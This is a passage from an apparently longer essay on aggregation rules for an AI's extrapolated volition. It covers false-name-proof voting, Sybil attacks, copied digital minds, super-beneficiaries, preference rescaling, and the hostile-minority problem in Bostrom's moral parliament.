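Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which rules remove the temptation. Voters rank a fixed set of options, and the rule turns their rankings into a probability for each option. The rule is anonymous, so it makes no difference who cast which vote, and neutral, so it treats all options alike. It satisfies participation if no voter ever does better by staying away. It is false-name-proof if no voter ever does better by casting extra votes, even votes that differ from the voter's real ranking. Conitzer calls a rule with both properties anonymity-proof, and proves that every neutral rule of this kind has the same form, for some fixed number *k* between 0 and 1:

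- With probability *k*, it chooses an option at random and ignores the votes.
- With probability 1 − *k*, it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every voter prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. Otherwise a fair coin decides between them.

With only two options, the draw always produces the same pair. The most responsive version, where *k* is zero, is then a unanimity rule that decides by coin toss whenever voters disagree.

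The proof for two options is short if one starts from conditions that Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, set out. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that A wins with *a* votes for A and *b* votes for B. Participation means that another vote for A never lowers *P*. False-name-proofness means that someone who has already voted for A cannot gain from a second vote for A, so once A has one vote, further votes never raise *P* either. *P* therefore stays the same whether A has one vote or a million. The same reasoning applies to B's supporters, so whenever both options have at least one vote,

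*P*(*a*, *b*) = *P*(1, 1) = 1/2.

The last step uses neutrality, since a rule that treats both options alike cannot favour either in a tie. If only A has votes, *P* is constant at 1 − *k*/2.

Suppose ten voters use the most responsive version of the rule. If all ten want A, they get A. If one of them switches to B, A's chance falls to 50 percent and stays there until the last supporter of A switches too. With nine voters for A and one for B, an average of five voters get their choice, compared with nine under majority voting.

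Adding options makes even a unanimous favorite less likely to win. If all ten voters rank A first among *m* options, A wins only if the draw includes it, which has a probability of 2/*m*. The probability is two-thirds with three options and 2 percent with a hundred. An AI choosing among possible futures would have far more than a hundred options, so someone would have to cut the list to two before the vote, and that person would have more influence than the voters.

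Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study a weaker requirement, that nobody should gain by repeating their own honest ballot. This suits exact copies well, because they want the same things as the original. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if a rule doesn't use chance and satisfies both this requirement and participation, a repeated ballot never changes the outcome. The weaker requirement means that the original voter must like the result at least as much without the repeat. Participation means that the repeat, who has the same ranking, must like the result at least as much with its own ballot counted. Rankings contain no ties, so the two results are the same. Such a rule can respond to which rankings people hold, but not to how many people hold each. It also can't be neutral. If one voter wants A and another wants B,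 swapping the names of the options leaves the same two ballots, yet a neutral rule would have to change the winner.

Designers who give up neutrality can avoid coin tosses. For instance, they could keep the status quo unless everyone votes to change it. One objection then blocks a change, so extra objectors add nothing, and no number of supporters can override it. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an outcome to be easier than bringing one about, but this rule lets any single voter block any change, so one wrongly included being could veto its own down-weighting.

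### When extra identities have a price

Opening another account usually takes some effort, and Wagman and Conitzer found that even a small cost can make a rule much more responsive. In their model each voter casts one vote free and pays *c* for every further vote, where *c* is a fraction of what winning is worth to that voter. Majority voting tempts people to cheat because one more vote in a tied election raises their side's chance from 50 to 100 percent. Wagman and Conitzer spread that jump over many votes, so that each vote of A's lead adds only *c* to A's chance. If A is level or ahead and B has at least one vote,

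*P*(*a*, *b*) = min(1, 1/2 + *c*(*a* − *b*)).

Under this rule, an option that receives all the votes wins outright. The rule provably follows the majority at least as closely as any other neutral rule that satisfies participation and removes the incentive to cheat.

The improvement depends on voters paying for their own extra votes. Suppose two people want A, two want B, and *c* is 0.15. If both supporters of A cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each gains 0.3 for a payment of 0.15. To prevent this, each vote that extends A's lead must add less to A's chance as A's side grows. The vote that takes A from *k* votes to *k* + 1 must add *c*/*k*. With ten voters and *c* at 0.05, A's chances of winning are as follows.

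| Votes for A and B | Majority voting | Extra votes are free | Each extra vote costs 0.05 | The same, if groups can share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 8 to 2 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| 7 to 3 | 100% | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 6 to 4 | 100% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A larger electorate helps the rule pick the majority's choice only if groups can't share costs. Without sharing, chance plays a part only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*) votes. Such narrow leads become rare as the number of independent voters grows, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice. With sharing, the rule may fall far short of that however many people vote. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and two-thirds of a very large electorate prefer A, B still wins at least 40 percent of the time.

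In an extrapolation base, the prize is influence over the whole future, so a copy would cost very little in comparison. Suppose winning is worth a trillion dollars to a voter who can make a slow copy for one dollar, so that *c* is a trillionth. If all but one of 8 billion humans wanted A, A would have only a 50.8 percent chance of winning, even without cost sharing. Digital workers that earn more than their hardware costs would make extra votes profitable, so it would not be safe to assume that *c* is positive.

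Designers would also have to know the lowest price anyone could pay for an extra vote. If they set the rule for today's hardware and copying later became ten times cheaper, cheating would be worthwhile again. And a price discourages people only from buying votes, so minds that companies create as workers would still count fully under Wagman and Conitzer's rule.

### Douceur and the need for an authority

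Another approach is to detect extra identities and remove them. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed in 2002 how hard this is in a network of computers that has nobody in charge. A Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. A computer that knows the others only through their messages can tell two participants from one only by setting a task that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that such tests have several weaknesses:

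- A participant with the resources of 1,000 of the weakest participants can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, one participant can pass as any number by using the same machine for each test in turn.
- If existing members can vouch for newcomers, a group that obtains enough accepted identities can vouch for as many false ones as it likes.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest participant can gain several identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers needed for each newcomer, it can gain 100.

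Douceur concluded that only a central authority can reliably prevent the attack, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone at once, which he thought unrealistic for large systems. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites this result alongside Cheng and Friedman's proof that no reputation system can resist false identities if it treats all participants symmetrically, although some asymmetric systems can. The problem is already large in practice. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, to only about 17,000 humans, or roughly 88 agents per human.

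An AI capable of extrapolating volitions might serve as the authority. To model each mind, it would need to see more than messages, and an empty account has no mind to model. But if a country refused to let it inspect the computers there, it might see only messages from them, and Douceur's limits would apply again.

The AI would not have to check every voter. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure for majority elections in which the authority checks enough of the leading side's voters to outnumber the other side, removes any who fail to identify themselves, and starts again with the remaining votes. Suppose A leads by seven to three, but all seven votes for A come from one person. The authority checks four of them. That person can identify themselves for only one, so three votes are removed and A leads by four to three. The next check removes three more, and B wins by three to one.

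The down-weighting assumption works well here because false identities lose their influence once the authority finds them, nobody behind them has a claim to keep that influence, and the AI can finish checking before it acts on the result.

### Why verification does not remove copies

Now suppose that the seven votes for A come from a digital mind and six copies of it. The authority checks four voters and finds that all of them are real minds that want A. A wins seven to three, and further checks would not change the result, because every copy meets the criterion for entering the base.

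Physical checks have the same weakness. Some proposals for online voting rely on "pseudonym parties", where people register in person. These work because a human has only one body, but each copy of an AI could attend in its own robot body. An authority could refuse to treat copies as separate voters, but it would then be deciding what counts as a voter. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of one AI are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that measure, seventeen new copies might count as one agent, at least at first.

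Real copies also change which result is right. If one person casts seven votes for A and three others vote for B, B should win under majority voting, by three to one, but if the seven votes come from seven minds that want A, A should win. Many people would still call that result unfair if someone made the six copies to win the vote, but they would be objecting to how the majority came about, which Conitzer's model does not represent.

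The two-option proof depends only on the number of votes on each side, not on whether the extra votes are false. It therefore also applies to real copies, provided that making them costs nothing and they want what the original wants. A rule that gives every mind an equal vote, treats both options alike, never penalises a mind for being in the base and never rewards copying must give each option an even chance whenever two minds disagree.

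The conclusion that designers should ignore the extra votes rests only on an analogy between copies and false accounts. Unlike ignoring a false account, ignoring a copy may wrong a being with interests of its own. The theorem also doesn't rule out a system that tracks who copied whom and gives an original and its copies one share between them, because such a system isn't anonymous in Conitzer's sense. The case against sharing has to rest on its unfairness to copies who have become different people and on the ways factions could evade it.

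The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings. Rules that add up the strength of preferences reward copying too, since each copy adds its own preferences to the sum. Bargaining can also reward it, though less obviously. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example that uses the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing the gains from cooperation. Producing anything takes three resources, of which one party owns one and another owns two. The formula gives each party half of the gains. If the owner of two resources poses as two parties with one resource each, each of the three apparent parties gets a third, so that owner gets two-thirds. An owner who gave one of the resources to a loyal copy would get the same result without deceiving anyone. The example doesn't show that every bargaining formula rewards splitting.

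Conitzer and Yokoo distinguish false names from collusion, in which a real person lends their identity to someone else. Copies who vote together resemble colluders more than false accounts, and would probably be willing to share costs. Wagman and Conitzer's results for groups are therefore a better guide to copied minds than their more encouraging results for individuals.

### Similar minds and shared evidence

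Recent work considers how similar two voters are, rather than whether they are the same. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, want to stop propagandists from flooding news feeds with thousands of variations on one message. Given a measure of the distance between messages, their method makes near-copies share their weight, which caps a campaign's total weight however many variations it produces. A propagandist can exceed the cap only by writing messages that are genuinely different.

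For an extrapolation base, the result would depend on how the designers measured the distance between voters. If they compared only what voters want, and nine of the ten voters agreed, the simplest version of the method would give half of the weight to the nine together and half to the lone dissenter, much as Conitzer's rule would. Nine humans who had reached the same view independently would lose as much influence as nine copies. Comparing memories and life histories would leave the humans with more influence, but, as with shared votes, factions could get around it by making minds that differed in everything except their politics.

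Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that it is generally impossible to tell from reports alone whether they agree because they share a source or because several independent sources support the same conclusion. In one experiment, language-model agents reported on documents that all traced back to a single piece of evidence, and a simple method combined their reports as if they were independent. The method's range of likely answers contained the truth 94 percent of the time with one report but only 26 percent of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow.

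Copies in an extrapolation base would cause the same error if the AI treated agreement between volitions as evidence about what is right. A thousand fresh copies that reach the same conclusion from the same starting point provide little more evidence than one copy does, so the AI could reasonably discount their agreement. But a vote can also express a claim to be taken into account, and a copy may have such a claim even if it adds no evidence.

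## Including super-beneficiaries: when a few beings outweigh everyone else

Copies gain influence through numbers, but if the aggregation rule adds up how strongly beings want things, a single mind could gain as much influence by wanting something intensely enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the utility monsters that troubled one of Moret's critics in a 1974 argument against utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. A utility monster gains far more from every sacrifice than others lose by making it, so utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give up everything to it, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

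Shulman and Bostrom avoid Nozick's term "utility monster" because it might insult a being that has great needs or could live extraordinarily well. They use "super-beneficiary" and "super-patient" instead. A super-beneficiary gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. A super-patient has a higher moral status than humans, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. Some philosophers deny that super-patients are possible because they think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

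Designers who weighted votes by moral status would give a super-patient extra votes directly. It is less obvious what a super-beneficiary would get, because an extrapolation counts what beings want, not how well their lives go.

### Greater welfare and greater influence

Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways, most of which would raise their welfare more than their influence. For example, computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It would gain far more than a human from another year of electricity, but it would still have only one vote unless designers allocated votes by amount of experience. If preference strengths were summed instead, its speed would give it more influence only if it wanted those extra years more intensely than a human wants one extra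 year.

A digital mind might also feel more pleasure than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Engineers could build minds without this imbalance. However, a mind that feels intense pleasure might not have intense desires, and might be content and ask for little. It could still affect the result without any say of its own, because humans who want as much happiness as possible in the world would use their influence on its behalf.

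Other minds might have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. In a sum, this wish adds the same amount to every option that leaves fourteen stars in place, so it doesn't affect the choice among them. Such wishes become dangerous under rules that reward an AI for the number of satisfied beings, like the rule Moret rejected.

Because the sum adds up the strength of preferences, a being whose preferences are a thousand times as strong as a human's has a thousand times the influence, whether or not satisfying them would make its life better.

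Designers could try to avoid this by weighting each being by its capacity for welfare. The result would depend on how welfare grows with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the cost of building the mind, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare for the money, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, so this weighting would probably favour someone other than humans.

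### Why preference strengths need an added scale

Economists measure the strength of a person's preferences by looking at gambles. Suppose Alice prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and is indifferent between a coffee and a coin toss that gives her either tea or water. Coffee then lies halfway between the other two for her. Enough choices of this kind yield a utility function *u*, which gives every outcome a number. But her choices fit

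*a* × *u* + *b*

just as well, for any positive *a* and any *b*. If someone multiplied all her numbers by a thousand, she would still make exactly the same choices. As MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out, utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that Alice cares twice as much about tea over coffee as Bob does about beer over vodka.

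The economist W. S. Jevons had made a similar point in 1871, in a passage that opens Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016). He argued that, for all anyone knows, one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If the ratio were the same for everything, nobody could ever discover the difference. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists since the 1930s have also accepted that minds are inscrutable to one another.

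Extrapolation would not supply the missing scale. An AI could know every choice that two beings would make after unlimited reflection and still not know which of them cared more. It would need another standard, such as the intensity of their emotions. People compare strengths of feeling in everyday life. Levy and Peart note that the economist P. H. Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about the science of such comparisons, yet the people in his models make them without difficulty. Humans may be roughly right about each other because their brains are alike. That basis for comparison is missing for a mind with a very different design, so whoever chose the scale would also be choosing how much influence that mind had.

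### One hundred people against one being

Suppose an AI is considering a plan under which 100 people each lose 1 unit and one being gains 1,000, and assume for now that someone has supplied a common scale for these units. A plain sum favours the plan, since the gain of 1,000 exceeds the total loss of 100. But if the scale overstated the being's preferences by more than a factor of ten, the sum should have gone against the plan, and no one's choices would reveal the mistake.

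Designers could instead rescale everyone to the same range by setting each individual's worst option to 0 and best to 1. With only two options, each person then loses 1 and the being gains 1, so the people win by 100 to 1. Giving everyone one vote would produce the same result.

Now suppose there are 1,000 copies of the being and each would gain from the plan. They win by 1,000 to 100 even after rescaling. In general, if *m* beings each gain *G* and *n* people each lose *L*, a plain sum favours the beings when

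*mG* > *nL*,

and the rescaled sum favours them when *m* > *n*. Rescaling takes away the advantage of strong preferences but leaves the advantage of numbers.

A being might even get extra weight now for the copies it will later split into. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, imagine six people sharing a cherry pie. One slice, a sixth of the pie, gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. Then one of the six announces plans to be surgically divided into 100 people next week. On some theories of personal identity, those 100 people already exist and share a body until the operation, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Giving that body the whole pie instead of one slice would give each of the 100 an extra 31 units, or 3,100 in all, while the other five people would lose only 160 in total.

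Nobody in this story has unusually strong preferences, so rescaling them would not help. Briggs and Nolan find the result absurd on its face. They suggest that utilitarians might add up the welfare of stages in people's lives instead of whole persons, so that a shared stage counts once, but they allow that a determined utilitarian could accept the conclusion. If designers of an extrapolation base counted future copies as already present, a digital mind with a thousand copies definitely scheduled could demand a thousand votes today. The designers can avoid this by giving one vote to each mind running at the time of the decision.

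### What equal say leaves out

Rescaling aims to give every being an equal say, but designers can do this in several ways. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that giving everyone the same range from worst option to best was especially fair, since one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make the values of all their options add up to 1. Designers would also have to choose which options to include in the range.

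Rescaling preferences separately for each decision means that no decision can count as mattering more to one being than to another. A person whose life is at stake gets the same weight as someone with a mild preference. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also show that this method can produce cycles across decisions, as majority voting can, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. They prefer to rescale once, across all the decisions that might arise.

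That change can let the being's preference decide the plan again. Suppose each of the 100 people has preferences spread evenly over 150 units across all possible futures, while the being cares only about this plan. Each person loses 1/150 of their range, for a total of 0.67. The being gains its entire range, which counts as 1 and outweighs the group's loss.

All-or-nothing preferences cause the same trouble with moral theories, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat as formally similar to people. Suppose Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. She could save her family from a murderer by lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, she should not lie, even if her confidence in the absolute theory were only 0.000001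 percent.

Their own proposal is to equalise variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. They picture each theory starting with all options valued equally and having the same budget for departing from that. This reduces the power of all-or-nothing preferences. If half of all possible futures would satisfy the being's one wish, the being gains 2 standard deviations when it is granted (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance). The 100 people would lose about 2.3 between them, so they narrowly win.

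But the being's gain depends on how rare its wish is. If a fraction *p* of possible futures would satisfy it, the gain is

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

standard deviations. For a wish that one future in a million would satisfy, that is about 1,000, and the being wins again. It has no more influence than anyone else on average, but it has saved all of it for a single decision.

| Rule | Weight for the plan, one being | Weight for the plan, 1,000 copies | Weight against, 100 people |
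|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Equal range within this decision | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Equal range across all futures | 1 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Equal variance, half of futures satisfy the wish | 2 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| Equal variance, one future in a million satisfies it | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.3 |

Such rules also reward strategic preferences. In the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong notes that any rescaling rule is vulnerable to lying unless it lets one party dictate or sometimes picks an outcome that could be improved for some without making others worse off. People could not easily lie to an AI that models their minds directly, but someone who builds a mind could make it sincerely hold the preferences that a clever liar would have reported.

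Shulman and Bostrom also object that equal say could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. They add that it ignores emotion and the other signs people use to judge how much somebody wants something. It also gives powerful parties no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may see no reason to cooperate.

Designers could answer the last objection by weighting each party by its bargaining power, so that a super-beneficiary would get no more than it could bargain for. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes close to "might makes right". Designers might avoid that by starting the bargaining from an artificial baseline, such as a lottery over who dictates the outcome. A second problem is that bargaining weights give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have.

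### When one being may have the better claim

All these rules try to stop one being from outweighing everyone else, but that outcome may not always be wrong. Chappell argues in *Negative Utility Monsters* that Nozick's example misleads people because they cannot really imagine such enormous well-being. There may also be a limit to how well a life can go. Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up 50 more good years for a coin toss between 100 good years and instant death, which suggests that 100 years are worth less than twice as much as 50.

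Suffering has no such limit. Chappell therefore imagines a being that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Chappell would give the being all of a large pile of unowned resources, and many people might agree. One explanation is that benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off. This view allows another monster, a being so badly off that giving it the slightest relief would justify great harm to everyone else.

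If Chappell is right, a rule that protects humans from super-beneficiaries can also fail beings in desperate need. Scaling everyone's preferences to the same range would give a sufferer's wish for relief no more weight than a contented person's strongest wish, however trivial. Designers could guarantee relief from extreme suffering separately, as in the compromise for newly created minds.

### Building a mind that wants something very badly

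A faction that copies minds to gain votes has to pay for hardware to run them. If the AI instead added up the strength of everyone's preferences, the faction might need only one mind. If the AI read that strength from a number in the mind's software, the faction could multiply the number by a million without buying more hardware. Against 8 billion humans with a strength of 1 each, a single mind with a strength of a trillion would hold 99.2 percent of the total. A rival faction could respond with a mind whose preferences were a thousand times stronger, and hardware limits would not end the contest. Measuring strength by real emotion would make cheating harder, though an engineer might learn to produce that too.

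Yudkowsky's 2004 rule is vulnerable in a similar way because it gives a wish more weight when stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy supports it. Most humans have mixed feelings about important questions, but a mind built around a single aim could be passionate, settled and perfectly consistent. The rule also considers how many minds share a wish, which should stop one mind from steering the world alone. That mind might still be able to block changes, since Yudkowsky gave no formula for how far the strength of a wish can make up for having few supporters.

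The maker would need to give the mind a wish that survives extrapolation, as with a mind built to love a political party. Designers could also refuse to count certain preferences. Some philosophers exclude malicious wishes, or unreasonable ones such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count a wish only if the person endorses it or feels joy and stress about it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet such requirements. For example, a faction could build a mind that loves its friends and values knowledge, but cares a trillion times too much about a respectable cause.

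### A slight chance of an enormous interest

Designers may not know whether a being has any claim to influence. Suppose they multiply its preference strength by the probability that it has one. In the example of the 100 people, the plan then goes ahead if

*p* × 1,000 > 100,

so the being needs a probability above 10 percent. If it stood to gain a trillion units instead of a thousand, one chance in ten billion would be enough.

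The general formula for including doubtful beings gives the same answers. The loss from wrongly including this being is *I* = 100, and the loss from wrongly excluding it is *E*, which is 900 in the first case and almost a trillion in the second. In the second case, inclusion looks better even at a tiny probability, although the 100 people would permanently lose everything at stake. The argument now depends on trusting the figure of a trillion rather than on the down-weighting assumption, and a faction can raise that figure much more easily than critics can justify a lower probability.

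Large numbers of beings can have the same effect as intensity, as the ants did in Moret's proposal. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) calls it "Pascal's bugging" when a large enough population of small animals takes priority even though they are unlikely to be sentient. He thinks nobody can completely rule out sentience, even in microbes. He concludes that utilitarians should accept such implications in theory but may escape some of them in practice, partly because humanity's fate will probably determine how well other beings fare in the long run.

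*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reaches a similar result for the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects. If each can feel a millionth as much as a human, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, together they matter as much as 10 trillion humans. The essay leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject a premise.

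Equal say offers some protection. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor it partly to keep "fanatical" theories from determining every decision. In one of their examples, someone has 0.0001 percent confidence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Without rescaling, that theory would settle almost every question about lying. With equal ranges within each decision, a being with a one-in-a-million chance of standing would have at most a millionth of a person's weight, so matching the 100 people would take at least 100 million such beings.

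Jonathan Birch defends something close to the down-weighting assumption in *The Edge of Sentience*, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review. He argues that the harm from treating a non-sentient being as sentient is often less serious and "more controllable" than the harm from the opposite mistake. The reviewers reply that caution can favour either side. If a runaway trolley is about to destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, saving the ants is not clearly the cautious choice. If you saved the ants and they turned out to feel nothing, you could not undo your neighbour's death.

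### Can the others reduce its weight?

Under equal voting, a few super-beneficiaries would be easy to down-weight, but there would be little to correct, because a single being has almost no effect on the result. One being among 8 billion humans could not block a decision that required a nine-tenths majority, so the others could down-weight it without its agreement, unless it had already made copies of itself.

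Under a plain sum, the same being can block a proposal to reduce its own weight. Suppose all 100 people support such a proposal so that they can stop the plan. They stand to save 100 units and the being stands to lose 1,000, so the proposal fails by the same margin that allowed the plan to pass. It could pass only if the being agreed, and a mind built to pursue one aim above all others has a strong reason to refuse.

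Reviewers would also find it hard to show that a super-beneficiary's weight was wrong. They could discover that a supposedly sentient being feels nothing. But if designers had only overstated how much it cares, reviewers could not tell from its choices, which would fit the lower figure and the higher one equally well.

Designers could use a weighted sum to choose outcomes and equal votes to decide who counts and how much. The 100 people could then vote to reduce the being's weight, although 1,000 copies of it could outvote them. The voting rule would need protection from the start, or the being could use its weight in the sum to abolish it. Designers could instead require every decision to pass under both rules. The being's plan would then fail because it would get only one vote in 101, but the being could still veto its own demotion and anything else it intensely opposed.

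A compromise on resources might make the disagreement over weights less important. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Measured by total well-being, the last option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be a fortune.

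A plain sum would not reliably choose this compromise. Let *S* be what super-beneficiaries would gain from having everything, and *H* what humans would. Moving the last 0.01 percent to the humans costs the super-beneficiaries 0.0001 × *S* and brings the humans about 0.9 × *H*. The sum therefore leaves humans their share only if

*S* < 9,000 × *H*.

If the super-beneficiaries cared more than that, or if the chosen scale implied that they did, humans would get nothing. A bargaining rule would be more likely to reach the compromise, since each side gives up something that matters little to it. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping such an arrangement stable once one side has the power to override the other. Humans would have to secure their 0.01 percent before super-beneficiaries had enough weight to take it away.

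## Including a minority that wants others harmed: Cederborg's objection to a bargaining rule

How well a bargaining rule would protect humans from super-beneficiaries depends on what happens if talks fail, because that determines what each side can demand. One version of CEV handles failed talks with an imaginary lottery, which gives extra power to anyone who wants others to suffer.

### The parliament and its lottery

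Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, devised the parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who assigns 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up everything else in exchange for that donation.

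Under majority voting, the egoist delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has all the delegates act as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, distinguish this from picking a dictator at random, because delegates can first agree to vote for a compromise. If talks fail, however, each delegate votes for their own favourite, and drawing one ballot then lets one random member decide everything. Which compromises delegates will accept therefore depends on how they expect to fare under this random-dictator fallback.

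In the parliamentary version of CEV, each delegate represents one person's extrapolated volition instead of a moral theory, and the delegates vote once, on what the AI should do with the future. Extrapolated people are supposed to know everything the AI knows, so the AI would have to hide from them that the lottery is imaginary.

### Cederborg's fanatics

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Thomas Cederborg (2023) imagines a few fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. Without an agreement, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, and they are not bluffing to get a better deal. The other delegates believe this vote might be the one drawn.

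The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for near certainty of a lesser one. The heretics would make the same trade if the maximum is bad enough. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if a superintelligence could devise something far worse.

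Fanatics can also divide their victims. In a later comment, Cederborg supposes that half the heretics would be willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare the willing half if they vote to punish the other half, and the converts can remove the threat to themselves only by accepting.

### The arithmetic of a hostile 1 percent

In a 2023 note on Arbital's CEV article, Yudkowsky accepted the objection as more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

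His explanation relies on what he calls negative skew, meaning that an enemy can use the same resources to do someone far more harm than a friend could do them good. Suppose a good future is worth +1 to each ordinary member, an empty future is worth 0, and a future chosen by a hostile dictator is worth −*D*. If a fraction *h* of the members are hostile and the rest all want the same good future, the fallback is worth

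(1 − *h*) − *Dh* = 1 − (1 + *D*)*h*

to an ordinary member. With *D* at 100 and *h* at 1 percent, this is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. The majority would rather have an empty future than no deal. The hostile members can therefore demand all the resources in return for not hurting anyone, and the others would still be better off accepting.

The fallback is worth exactly nothing when

*h* = 1 / (1 + *D*),

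which is 1/101, or about 0.99 percent, when *D* is 100. At 0.1 percent it is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899. If value is proportional to resources, ordinary members would refuse to give up more than 10.1 percent of them. That is still 101 times the hostile members' share of the population. A harmless group of the same size could demand at most 0.1 percent.

One commenter on Cederborg's post wanted a smaller example, such as five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. With one hostile member in five, the break-even value of *D* is 4, so if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good, the other four would rather have no cake than leave the choice to the lottery.

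The break-even share is even lower when ordinary members disagree with each other. If each values a future chosen by another ordinary member at only 0.5, the share falls from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

The majority makes all these concessions to prevent something that cannot happen. It bargains as though it might lose to a hostile 1 percent, but the real vote goes to the most popular option, so the 1 percent would lose.

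Hostile members gain influence in the parliament by raising the stakes for everyone else. Newberry and Ord had argued that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence simply by treating more decisions as high-stakes. That is a reasonable defence against a theory that places enormous weight on its own aims, but not against hostile members. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, suggests that this gap was easy to miss because the moral theories one person takes seriously rarely call for other theories to suffer, whereas some people want others to suffer.

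### The most they could demand and what they might get

The hostile members can demand everything, but they won't necessarily get it. The majority could also hold out, since the hostile members gain little from a lottery they have only a 1 percent chance of winning. How the parties divide the gains from a deal depends on the bargaining formula, which Yudkowsky's example doesn't specify.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) examines the best-known bargaining formula, the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the fallback, each raised to a power that reflects that party's weight. The paper applies the formula to moral theories, but it can also be applied to the two groups here, weighted by their numbers.

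Suppose that the hostile members would be almost as happy with all the resources, used harmlessly, as with hurting everyone. Counting either as worth 1 to them, the fallback is worth *h* to them. Each group then gets the value of its fallback plus its share of what the deal adds, and what the deal adds is the avoided harm, *Dh*. The hostile members' share of the resources is therefore

*h* + *Dh*²,

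up to a maximum of 100 percent. The first term is what a harmless group of the same size would get, and the second is the reward for wanting harm.

| Hostile share of the base | Value of the fallback to others | Most that the hostile could demand | What the Nash formula gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 10.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | −0.01 | 100% | 2% |
| 5% | −4.05 | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | −9.1 | 100% | 100% |

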